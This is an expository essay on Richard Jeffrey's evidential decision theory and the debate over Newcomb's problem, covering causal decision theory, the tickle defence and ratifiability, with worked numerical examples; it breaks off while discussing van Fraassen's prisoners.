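# Richard Jeffrey and the Causal Decision Theorists: The Newcomb Debate and His Later Revisions

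## Jeffrey's 1965 theory and Newcomb's problem, 1963 to 1969

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. The usual advice is to maximise expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the act with the largest sum. Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each outcome given that she performs the act. Causal decision theorists consider only how likely the act is to bring about each outcome, and ignore what the act merely indicates. The two methods give the same answer in most choices. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known case where their answers differ.

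Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) founded the evidential theory with *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He was an American philosopher of probability who wrote his doctorate under Carl Hempel and spent the last decades of his career at Princeton. He kept revising his answer to Newcomb's problem until the end of his life. In a review of Jeffrey's last book, *Subjective Probability*, Fitelson (2005) noted that Jeffrey takes back much of his earlier view in the final section.

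### The desirability of an act

Earlier theories, such as the one Leonard Savage published in 1954, treated acts, states of the world and outcomes as different kinds of thing. Jeffrey treated them all as propositions, which can be true or false. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* lists this first among his departures from Savage. In Jeffrey's theory, an option is a proposition the agent can make true, and choosing is deciding to make it true. Because acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, one scale of value covers them all. As Jeffrey points out in his undated manuscript *Decision*, a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she cannot affect the weather.

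Jeffrey's name for the scale is desirability. For an act A,

des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × des(S & A),

where the sum runs over a set of states S, exactly one of which must be true, and P(S | A) is the agent's probability for S on the supposition that A is true. In words: how good, on average, would she expect things to be if she learned that A was true? Evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest desirability.

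Jeffrey's theory uses the agent's own preferences and opinions. It requires them to be coherent but does not restrict their content. Someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched breaks none of its rules, as Hájek (2004) remarks in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*.

An example from *Decision* shows how the averaging works. Suppose you would rather be dead tomorrow than dishonoured today, and you mean to kill yourself if you are dishonoured. With the probabilities Jeffrey assigns, death has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour −2.9. Yet escaping dishonour ranks below escaping death, at 5.5 against 6.8, because even if you learn that you have kept your honour, there is still an even chance that you will be dead tomorrow. A proposition's desirability reflects everything that its truth would lead you to expect, for whatever reason.

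### The smoker who argues by dominance

Jeffrey let the probabilities of the states depend on the act to avoid a fallacy, which he discussed in a section of his first chapter. The fallacy misapplies dominance, the seemingly indisputable principle that an act which is better in every state of the world should be chosen. A smoker in Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* (2004) commits it by reasoning that, whether or not they die early, they would rather have had their cigarettes, and so they should smoke.

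Both comparisons are correct and the conclusion is still a bad one, since smoking makes an early death more likely. Put numbers on it. Say a long life is worth 1 and a short one 0, and that smoking adds an amount s to either. The chance of a long life is .27 for a smoker and .59 for someone who quits. (Section 6.1.3 of the book appears to attach these two figures to the wrong acts; the argument needs them this way round.) Then:

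des(smoke) = .27 × (1 + s) + .73 × s = .27 + s

des(quit) = .59 × 1 + .41 × 0 = .59

Quitting is the better choice unless s, the value of smoking, is at least .32, or 32% of the value of a long life. By the dominance argument, smoking is the better choice for any s above zero.

The same algebra shows when dominance reasoning is safe. If the probability of each state is the same whichever act the agent performs, the difference in desirability between two acts is the probability-weighted average of their differences in each state. When one act is better in every state, that average is positive. So for Jeffrey, dominance follows from maximising desirability when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise it gives no reason to choose an act.

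Another way to block the smoker's argument is to keep the unconditional probabilities and insist that he redraw his table with states that are independent of what he does. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* separates probabilistic independence (learning the act does not change the probability of the state) from causal independence (the act has no influence on the state). It counts the clarity of the probabilistic notion as an advantage of Jeffrey's approach, because philosophers have never agreed on what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. Jeffrey's formula leaves causation out, which makes no difference in the smoker's case because smoking lowers the probability of a long life by causing disease.

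### Two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore radiation laboratory in California, devised a case in which one kind of independence holds and the other doesn't. Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at what he later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick discussed the problem in his Princeton dissertation that year. Jeffrey's book came out two years later, but Jeffrey later said he had missed the problem. It reached a wide public only with Nozick's 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

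The set-up, which Schmidtz and Wright (2008) restate in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, is this. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone, or you may take both. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already made a prediction about yours. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put the million in. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. (Nozick closed a loophole in a footnote: if the being foresaw that you would toss a coin, it also left the box empty.)

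Let A be taking both boxes and B the opaque box's being empty.

| | Opaque box full (not-B) | Opaque box empty (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box (not-A) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes (A) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose you care only about the money, value each dollar equally, and think the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever way people choose. Then:

des(not-A) = .9 × 1,000,000 + .1 × 0 = $900,000

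des(A) = .1 × 1,001,000 + .9 × 1,000 = $101,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff, by almost $800,000. But in each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, whether or not the million is there. The predictor has already acted, and nothing you do now will move any money. By dominance, taking both is the better choice.

The conflict arises even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss, so it can't be dismissed on the ground that the predictor's powers are fantastic. If the predictor's accuracy is p, the desirability of taking one box is 1,000,000p and that of taking both is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). These are equal at p = .5005, so taking one box has the higher desirability at any accuracy above 50.05%. An observant friend might well predict that accurately. In general, Jeffrey's formula favors one box whenever that choice makes the probability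 of the million, conditional on the choice, more than .001 higher than taking both does, where .001 is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger.

People who take one box usually point out that nearly everyone who took one box before them left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard reply, an analogy with two buttons marked "blonde" and "dark". Pressing the button that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. Those who press "blonde" end up richer, but a dark-haired person would be foolish to copy them. The analogy shows that the wealth of a group does not prove that its members chose well. It is weaker as an argument against Jeffrey, because the dark-haired person knows her hair colour, whereas the chooser in Newcomb's problem does not know which kind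 of person she is. Since the dark-haired person gives herself no chance of a million from pressing "blonde", pressing "dark" has the higher desirability on Jeffrey's theory too.

The better argument for two boxes in the same chapter involves a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. She would tell you to take both boxes whatever she saw. You know this in advance, so you can follow her advice without hearing it, or even without having such a friend. An evidential decision theorist has to reject advice that she knows any such friend would give. Worse, she would pay not to learn what is in the opaque box before choosing, because she would then take both boxes whatever she learned, and she now regards taking both as evidence that the opaque box is empty.

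### Nozick's two principles

Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a clash between two principles that most people accept without noticing that they can recommend different acts. The two are dominance and Jeffrey's rule, which is to maximise expected utility using the probabilities of the states conditional on the acts.

An obvious way to reconcile dominance with maximizing desirability is to apply dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Jeffrey had suggested this in 1965 and Nozick in his dissertation, though Nozick already had reservations because of Newcomb's example. One reason for the restriction is that dominance arguments depend on how the states are described. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" instead of "the box is full" and "the box is empty", taking one box pays $1,000,000 in the first state and nothing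 in the second, while taking both pays $1,000 and $1,001,000. Neither act dominates under this new description, but the desirability of each act is unchanged.

Nozick nonetheless rejected the restriction in 1969 because of cases like this one. A man may have inherited a gene that causes a terrible disease and also inclines its carriers towards an academic life. He has to choose between becoming an academic, which he would slightly prefer, and becoming an athlete. Choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so if the disease is bad enough, he should become an athlete under Jeffrey's rule. Nozick thought that absurd, since the man's choice of career has no effect on whether he has the gene.

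Nozick proposed asking whether the acts influence the states. If they do, as with the ordinary smoker, the agent should maximise expected utility using the conditional probabilities. If they do not, and one act dominates, she should perform the dominant act, even if it is evidence of something terrible. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes. It also means that Jeffrey's rule is wrong as a general rule, as Nozick said in a note. He added that Jeffrey thought it a special virtue of his theory that it avoided certain notions, and that these were very likely the ones needed to tell the cases apart.

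Nozick admitted that he used "influence" and "affect" more or less interchangeably and explained neither. Causal decision theorists tried to fill this gap in the next decade. Nozick also saw a flaw in his own example. The man's preference for the academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as his choosing it, and he knows his preference before he chooses, which raises the question of what the choice adds. He said it was unclear how to work out the details coherently. In the 1980s, Jeffrey's defenders based a reply on this point.

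Nozick was most bothered that people who find the gene case easy hesitate over the boxes. He tentatively suggested that the agent's act helps explain whether the opaque box is full or empty, because the being acted on a belief about that act. The act plays no similar part in explaining whether someone has a gene. People may therefore keep feeling that their choice influences whether the box was filled, even while granting that it does not. This explains the intuition but does not support it, and Nozick said he was not satisfied with his attempts.

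Nozick reported that people "seem to divide almost evenly" on Newcomb's problem, each half thinking the other silly. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% saying they would take both boxes and 31.2% only one.

### The smoking gene

Two prisoners who think alike can face a problem with the same structure as Newcomb's, without a predictor like Nozick's, which nobody has encountered. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, each serves five years if both confess and one year if both keep silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing is better whatever the partner does. Yet a prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does should expect to serve 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she keeps silent, so silence has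 the higher desirability.

A medical example came to dominate the literature. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer. He thought that a variant of some gene might incline its carriers to smoke and separately make them prone to the disease. The evidence has long since gone against this, but as a thought experiment it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, without the science fiction. Smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, and cancer to the empty box. On Fisher's hypothesis, as *Decision* puts it, smoking is bad news for smokers without being bad for their health. Quitting would be a sign that someone was in the low-risk group but would not put them there.

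If Jeffrey's smoker, who has a .27 chance of a long life if he smokes and .59 if he quits, comes to believe that a gene accounts for the whole difference, the calculation doesn't change. The desirability of smoking is still .27 + s, where s is the value he places on smoking, and that of quitting is still .59. He should still quit unless smoking is worth at least 32% of a long life to him. But his old argument, that he would rather have smoked however things turn out, no longer contains a mistake about what smoking does. The tobacco companies promoted the genetic explanation on the assumption that people who believed it would go on smoking, but by Jeffrey's 1965 formula the belief gave people no reason to do so.

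## The causal theories of choice, 1978 to 1981

Nozick wanted people to ask whether their acts influence the states they care about, but he never defined influence. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested building the question into the calculation by replacing Jeffrey's probability of a state conditional on the act with the probability of a conditional sentence, "If I were to perform this act, that state would obtain." Gibbard and Harper developed the suggestion into a theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976, published 1978). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the paper also drew the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory.

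### Gibbard and Harper's U and V

Gibbard and Harper start from the thought that someone facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. This differs from asking what she should believe on learning that she performs it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what would have happened if Germany had had them, we imagine Hitler using them and perhaps winning the war. If we suppose that Germany really did have them, we still know that Hitler never used any, so we infer that something stopped him, such as sabotage.

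Conditional probability goes with the second kind of supposing. Gibbard and Harper use the first kind, and they set two formulas side by side. Write A □→ O for "if I did A, outcome O would result". Then:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × des(O)

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × des(O)

V is Jeffrey's desirability, which measures how welcome the news of the act would be. U measures how well the act serves the agent's goals, and Gibbard and Harper held that a rational agent maximises U.

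In Newcomb's problem, "if I took only the opaque box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" are both true if the million is in the opaque box and both false if it isn't. So the two sentences are equally probable, even though the probability that the million is there is .9 given that you take one box and .1 given that you take both.

This works only if the conditionals are read in a particular way. Suppose the predictor is infallible, and you have taken both boxes and left with $1,000. It sounds true that if you had taken one box, you would still have found it empty. But it can also sound true that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would now be a millionaire. The second reading "backtracks" from the act to its causes, and U would be higher for taking one box if it were calculated that way. Causal decision theorists rule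 this reading out. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that their conditionals hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences. Their reading of "if" therefore already relies on a causal notion.

### Skyrms's causal hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper's formula also requires that there always be a fact about what would result from an act. Gallow illustrates the problem with a bet that costs $100 and pays back $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. You give each a probability of zero, so U(bet) is zero, and the formula permits a bet on which you are certain to lose at least $99.

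Brian Skyrms, whose version appeared in 1980, avoided such conditionals, which he thought ambiguous. He first asks what lies outside the agent's influence and makes a difference to how her acts turn out. Let each K be one full specification of those factors, and let the Cs be the possible consequences. Skyrms works out the value of the act under each K and then averages, using the unconditional probabilities of the Ks:

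U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | A & K) × des(A & K & C)]

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, applies this to Fisher's smoking gene. A cigarette's pleasure is worth 2 and cancer −1,000. Given Armendt's probabilities, the values come out as follows:

| | Has the gene | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −843 | −153 |
| Refrain | −845 | −155 |

Smoking is better by about 2 in each column. Armendt's figures imply that the gene is about .85 probable given that the person smokes and .15 probable given that she refrains. Jeffrey weights each row by its own conditional probabilities, which gives smoking a score of about −740 and refraining about −260. Skyrms weights both rows by the same P(K), so smoking scores higher however likely the gene is.

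The agent need not be sure of the causal story, because the Ks can also include her doubts about it. If she assigns even a .01 probability to the hypothesis that smoking adds 20 percentage points to her risk of cancer, the expected loss is .01 × .2 × 1,000 = 2, which is enough to offset the advantage of smoking.

### Lewis's formula

Lewis gave his own version in *Causal decision theory* (1981). His Ks are dependency hypotheses. Each is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. An act's expected utility is

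U(A) = Σ P(K) × des(A & K).

In the two-box story, only two dependency hypotheses matter. On the first, the million is there, so you would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. On the second, the opaque box is empty, and you would get nothing or $1,000. Let m be your probability for the first. With A for taking both boxes, as before:

U(not-A) = m × 1,000,000 + (1 − m) × 0 = 1,000,000m

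U(A) = m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × 1,000 = 1,000,000m + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of m. The predictor's accuracy may affect m, but not this difference.

Jeffrey's formula, applied to the same two hypotheses, is des(A) = Σ P(K | A) × des(A & K). Lewis keeps Jeffrey's desirabilities for each combination of act and hypothesis and changes only the weights, using P(K) instead of P(K | A). With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Jeffrey's formula again gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. If the agent's acts carry no information about K, the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree.

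Using P(K) is legitimate only because the act has no influence on which K is true. Using unconditional probabilities for states that do depend on the act would repeat the ordinary smoker's fallacy. The choice of states can also reverse the answer. Suppose we divide the Newcomb case into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with unconditional probabilities of .9 and .1. Lewis's formula would then give $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, as Jeffrey's does. Lewis can't allow these states, because once the prediction is in place, your choice determines whether it is right. As Khan (2023) points out in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Jeffrey's formula gives the same result however one divides up the possibilities.

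Lewis argued that the causal theories had "more in common than meets the eye". If it is always settled what each act would lead to, each K can be a list of conditionals giving the result of each act. The probability of "if I did A, O would result" is the total probability of the Ks that include it, so Gibbard and Harper's sum is the same as Lewis's with the terms grouped differently. When outcomes are a matter of chance, Lewis uses conditionals about what the chances would be. Skyrms describes the Ks differently, but he accepted Lewis's formulation once he could analyse the conditionals in his own way. Lewis called such differences minor compared with the theorists' shared advice to maximise U.

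The causal theorists still disagreed on some points. Lewis assumed "not without misgivings" that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. The philosopher James Joyce later rejected that assumption, arguing that if you never have a child, nothing in the actual world settles what her chance of growing up to be a dentist would have been. Such cases make no difference to Newcomb's problem, where all versions of the causal theory recommend taking both boxes.

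Lewis complained that the evidential rule recommends "managing the news". Someone who leaves the $1,000 behind gives it up for good news about a box whose contents she can't affect. An evidential decision theorist can correctly reply that this person wants the million itself and not just the pleasure of expecting it, since desirability measures how good the world would be if the news were true. Lewis's complaint still holds, because she gives up $1,000 without making the million any more likely, in the causal sense, to be there. But it will persuade only someone who already thinks that the causal sense is the one that matters.

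### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers turned their point about past winners into a taunt, asking two-boxers why they weren't rich if they were so smart. If 100 people take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 90 people in each group, the one-boxers average $900,000 and the two-boxers $101,000.

Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), preferred to say "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the irrational choice caused the reward. Of the 200 people, 100 faced a full box. The 90 who took it alone got $1,000,000, and the 10 who took both boxes got $1,001,000. Among those who faced an empty box, the two-boxers again did better by $1,000. Most two-boxers are poorer because the box they faced was empty.

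Both sides accept these figures. They disagree about whether to compare everyone who made one choice with everyone who made the other, or only people who faced the same boxes. Lewis considered whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, and concluded, to his regret, that they need not.

Lewis imagines that the predictor now promises a million dollars to anyone he expects to make whichever choice is irrational by Jeffrey's rule. If neither choice is irrational, he will never leave the million. If taking one box is irrational, the million is nearly certain given that you take one box and nearly ruled out given that you take both, so taking one box has the higher desirability and is rational by Jeffrey's rule after all. If taking both boxes is irrational, the promise makes that choice rational in the same way. If the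 choices tie, the predictor never leaves the million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and they don't tie. Each case leads to a contradiction, so the predictor can't keep his promise.

By an evidential decision theorist's standard, expecting a choice to be richly rewarded makes it rational, unless something else outweighs the reward. A two-boxer can consistently expect the reward and still call the choice irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff.

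In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow later tried to break the deadlock between one-boxers and two-boxers by treating the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they end up with, as the sign of rationality. This suits two-boxers, who add $1,000 to whatever the predictor has left. But a one-boxer who rejected Gibbard and Harper's reply has little reason to accept this measure, since it too takes the contents of the boxes as given.

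Causal decision theorists can concede to the taunt that if a person knew in advance that she would meet the predictor, and could train herself to take one box, the training would influence the prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can recommend this training and still hold that taking only one box is irrational once the boxes are in place.

### Death in Damascus

Taking both boxes is better for every value of m, so it doesn't matter whether the agent's opinion about the million shifts as she deliberates. In the published version of their paper, Gibbard and Harper described a case where such shifts do matter, using an old tale that *Death in Damascus* transcribes. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised because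 their appointment was in Aleppo.

Now suppose that the man knows how Death works. Weeks ahead, on the basis of highly reliable predictions, Death writes a city in an appointment book, and the man dies if and only if he is in that city on the day. Khan makes survival worth 10 and the journey cost 1:

| City in the appointment book | The man stays | The man flees |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0 | 9 |
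| Aleppo | 10 | −1 |

Jeffrey's rule gives a firm answer, which is to stay. If the book is right 99% of the time, staying has a desirability of .01 × 10 = .1, and fleeing has .01 × 9 + .99 × (−1) = −.9. The difference of 1 is the desirability lost by making the journey, and it is the same at any level of reliability that applies equally to both cities.

On the causal theory, let d be the probability that the appointment is in Damascus. Then:

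U(stay) = 10 × (1 − d) = 10 − 10d

U(flee) = 9d − (1 − d) = 10d − 1

Fleeing is better if d is above .55, and staying is better if it is below. But the man's own inclination is evidence about d, so whichever choice he settles on, the other looks far better. Once he is sure that he will stay, d rises to .99, and fleeing scores 8.9 against .1 for staying. Once he is sure that he will flee, d falls to .01, and staying scores 9.9 against −.9 for fleeing.

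According to Khan, Gibbard and Harper accepted this instability as the right answer. Later causal theorists let deliberation end at the point where the two acts are equally good. With a book that is right 99% of the time, the man is about 45% likely to flee at that point. (Khan gives .474, which these payoffs do not seem to yield.) If he has a suitable chance device, he can use it to choose with those odds. Otherwise he remains undecided.

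The case is awkward for the causal theory, but it doesn't show that Jeffrey's rule is right. A man who follows the rule and stays in Damascus is almost certain that Death is coming there and that he would live if he left.

### Causal notions and their cost

The causal theorists answered Newcomb's problem by using causation, a notion that Jeffrey had meant to do without. Each of their theories requires the agent to have opinions about what her acts can affect. Lewis opened his article by granting that the noncausal theory was "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical".

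Ellery Eells, a defender of Jeffrey's rule, objected that Skyrms's version requires a subtler understanding than a useful theory should demand. To pick out the right Ks, the agent has to grasp what is outside her influence and what is causally relevant to the outcome. Armendt replied that the theory draws on causal beliefs the agent already has. Newcomb's problem would pose no difficulty for Jeffrey's rule if she did not believe that the contents of the boxes were beyond her influence. This is a good reply to Eells, but it does not explain what influence is, so it does not address Jeffrey's reason for avoiding the notion.

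But the theories do not need every causal notion. Suppose you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, but the window will break whether you throw or not. According to all the causal theories, you should save your effort. The theories rely on what Gallow calls influence, which is whether the outcome depends on what you choose.

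Jeffrey came to agree that the evidential rule needed to give the causal theorists' answer in Newcomb problems. In the early 1980s he tried to get that answer without adding causation to the theory.

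## The tickle defence and ratifiability, 1981 to 1990

Nozick had noticed a flaw in his own gene example, which is that the man's preference is already a sign of the gene before he acts on it. The first attempt to get the causal answer from Jeffrey's formula started from this flaw. In a 1981 article and a 1982 book, Ellery Eells argued that if an agent knows her own beliefs and desires, her act adds nothing to this evidence. Jeffrey published a similar defence in 1981 and turned it into a new rule of choice in 1983.

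### Eells's argument

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the defence's name with an example. Suppose you feel a tickle in your left little finger whenever the million is in the opaque box, and never otherwise. Once you have noticed whether the tickle is there, your choice of boxes gives you no further information about the million. The tickle screens off the choice from the contents of the box, so Jeffrey's formula favours taking both. Nobody expects to feel such a tickle, but Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge screens off her choice in the same way. Philosophers call it a "metatickle".

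Let C be the common cause, such as the smoking gene or the trait that the predictor detects. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. As before, A is smoking or taking both boxes, and B is getting cancer or finding the opaque box empty. The argument has four steps.

1. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so C can influence her act only by influencing them. Given T, it makes no difference to the act whether C is present: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
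2. The agent knows T, so P(T) = 1 and T drops out: P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A) = P(C).
4. A is a sign of B only because it is a sign of C. So P(B | A) = P(B | C) × P(C) + P(B | not-C) × P(not-C), and P(B | not-A) is the same sum.

The act is no longer evidence about the state, so Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer as Lewis's. In Armendt's smoking case, smoking is better than refraining by 2, with or without the gene. Suppose that a woman's craving for cigarettes makes her 70% sure that she has the gene. If neither smoking nor refraining would change that probability, Jeffrey's formula gives smoking a value of −636 and refraining −638. The craving is bad news because it is evidence of the gene, but refraining would not remove that evidence.

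Step 1 is the weak point, because the common cause might act by another route, such as by affecting how she chooses in the light of her beliefs and desires. In a passage that Khan quotes, Eells replied that a rational agent will think any such influence insignificant beside that of her training, her genetic make-up and whatever else made her rational. This reply is more convincing for a smoking gene than for Newcomb's predictor, who might well make predictions by finding out whether people follow Jeffrey's rule or Lewis's. The agent could include her own rule in T, but then she would also need to know which rule she follows.

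Lewis granted that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also serve people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell exactly how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger answers that causal decision theory also demands a lot of agents, who must have an opinion about every relevant causal relationship, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory.

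That is a fair point about method, but the tickle defence has very little room for error with Newcomb's payoffs. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the gap between P(B | A) and P(B | not-A) is initially .8. If self-knowledge removes 99% of that gap, .008 remains, and Jeffrey's formula favours taking one box whenever the gap is above .001.

The defence also depends on one act in Newcomb's problem being better in every state. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a cinema-goer who badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes the word POPCORN, too fast for him to notice, exactly when there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the signal works on him. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there isn't. Since he is nearly sure that there is none, he should stay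 in his seat.

By Jeffrey's formula he should go, because his going would be a nearly certain sign of popcorn. Suppose he keeps recalculating to take account of his own inclinations, as Eells advised. Each calculation favours going, which makes him more confident that he will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. His act may end up independent of the popcorn, but only because he has become nearly sure that there is popcorn whether or not he goes, even though he has learned nothing about the vendor's stock.

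### Can deliberation get there?

In his 1981 article, "The Logic of Decision Defended", Jeffrey did not appeal to common causes. He held that "it is my credences and desirabilities at the end of deliberation" that matter for choice, rather than those at the start. Once a prisoner knows whether he has decided to confess, Jeffrey reasoned, he will learn almost nothing more about his partner's choice by acting on that decision.

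Huttegger complains that Eells and Jeffrey were cavalier about how an agent reaches this state of self-knowledge. Skyrms had tried to model the process in 1982. In his model, the agent begins with some probability r that she will take both boxes. Since her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box, r affects how likely she thinks it is to contain the million, and therefore how she rates the two acts. At each moment, r rises if taking both boxes has the higher desirability, falls if taking one box does, and stays the same if they tie.

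If the gap between P(B | A) and P(B | not-A) stays at .8, taking one box remains the better choice and r falls towards zero. To capture Eells's idea, Skyrms assumed instead that the gap shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap equals 3.2r(1 − r), which is .8 when she is evenly undecided. Taking one box is then better until r falls to about .0003, where the gap is .001, the acts tie and deliberation stops. Below that, taking both boxes is better, so r rises again. She ends up almost sure that she will take one box, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. She settles on both boxes only if r starts above about .9997.

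Eells answered in 1984 with a model in which the agent feels some urgency to act and so avoids indecision later in her deliberation. Huttegger objects that urgency is not among the beliefs and desires in Jeffrey's formula, so Eells had in effect built a new decision theory. It is also unclear why urgency should favour taking two boxes, since an agent who is in a hurry and 99.97% sure that she will take one box seems more likely to take one.

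Huttegger changes a different assumption. Skyrms's agent stops deliberating when the two acts tie, even though she still regards her choice as evidence about the box, and Huttegger sees no reason why she should stop then. In his model, P(B | A) and P(B | not-A) keep moving towards each other for as long as she deliberates, whatever the value of r, and once they are equal they stay equal. She may lean towards one box at first, but when the gap between the two probabilities falls below .001, taking both boxes has the higher expected utility and r rises to 1. Her final belief about the million depends on further details of the model, but she takes both boxes regardless.

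Huttegger assumes that the two probabilities converge, which is what Eells needed to show. He admits that they may not, for example if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover by reflection. This is a large exception, because a predictor with an excellent record is the kind that might know more about people than they know about themselves. Huttegger says that an agent who believes this about the predictor does not see herself as acting with "integrity", meaning purely on her beliefs, desires and the decision rule she accepts. A causal decision theorist can be in the same uncomfortable position, but she takes both boxes anyway.

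Khan then proved that the exact way in which the two probabilities converge makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, but does in Death in Damascus, where each city looks worse to the man as he leans towards it. Let x be the probability that Death's appointment is in Aleppo if the man stays in Damascus, and y the probability that it is in Aleppo if he flees there. With Khan's payoffs,

des(stay) = 10x

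des(flee) = 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

so the acts tie when x + y = .9. In Newcomb's problem the acts tie when the difference between two probabilities is .001, and as the probabilities converge, the difference has to pass that point. In Death in Damascus it is the sum that matters. If x and y approach each other by equal steps, which Khan thinks a plausible way for them to converge, their sum never changes, and the man's opening opinions settle what he does. With an appointment book that is right 99% of the time, x is .01 and y is .99. Their sum is 1, and they meet at .5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4. He ends up certain that he will stay.

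A causal decision theorist who deliberates in the same way ends up undecided between the cities. For Huttegger's agent to end up undecided too, x and y would generally have to converge by a less direct route, and at exactly the right speed relative to the change in r. Khan concludes that such a reconciliation looks forced.

### Ratifiable acts

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey revised his rule. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest desirability supposing the agent has finally decided on it. His motto was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." According to the entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, the agent first discards every act that is not ratifiable and then picks the remaining act with the highest desirability.

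This rule separates deciding from doing. Suppose that the predictor tracks decisions and is right about them 90% of the time. Once you know what you have decided, what you then do is no further evidence about the box. If you have decided on both boxes, the opaque one is 90% likely to be empty whatever you go on to do:

des(A, given a decision for both) = .9 × 1,000 + .1 × 1,001,000 = $101,000

des(not-A, given a decision for both) = .9 × 0 + .1 × 1,000,000 = $100,000

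If you have decided on one box, it is 90% likely to be full:

des(A, given a decision for one) = .9 × 1,001,000 + .1 × 1,000 = $901,000

des(not-A, given a decision for one) = .9 × 1,000,000 + .1 × 0 = $900,000

Either way, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, and the calculation uses nothing but conditional probabilities.

To apply the rule, the agent has to make sense of deciding on one act and performing another. Changing one's mind doesn't count, since that would be a new decision. In Jeffrey's examples, a stroke might stop a prisoner from carrying out his decision to confess, or a secret dose of a truth drug might make him confess after he had decided not to.

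Some problems, such as Death in Damascus, have no ratifiable act. The post *Back to ratificationism?* observes that rules of this kind often give no recommendation in the cases they are meant to address.

### Van Fraassen's prisoners

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen supplied the case that defeated the rule, a variant of the dilemma of two prisoners who think alike. Each gets 4 years if both confess and 1 year if both keep silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 10 years. In Jeffrey's version, a prisoner who has decided to confess is nearly sure that his partner will confess too, whatever he himself then does. He expects about 4 years if he confesses and about 10 if he keeps silent, so confessing is ratifiable. If he has decided on silence, he is nearly sure that his partner will keep silent too. He would then expect to go free by confessing, so silence is not ratifiable.

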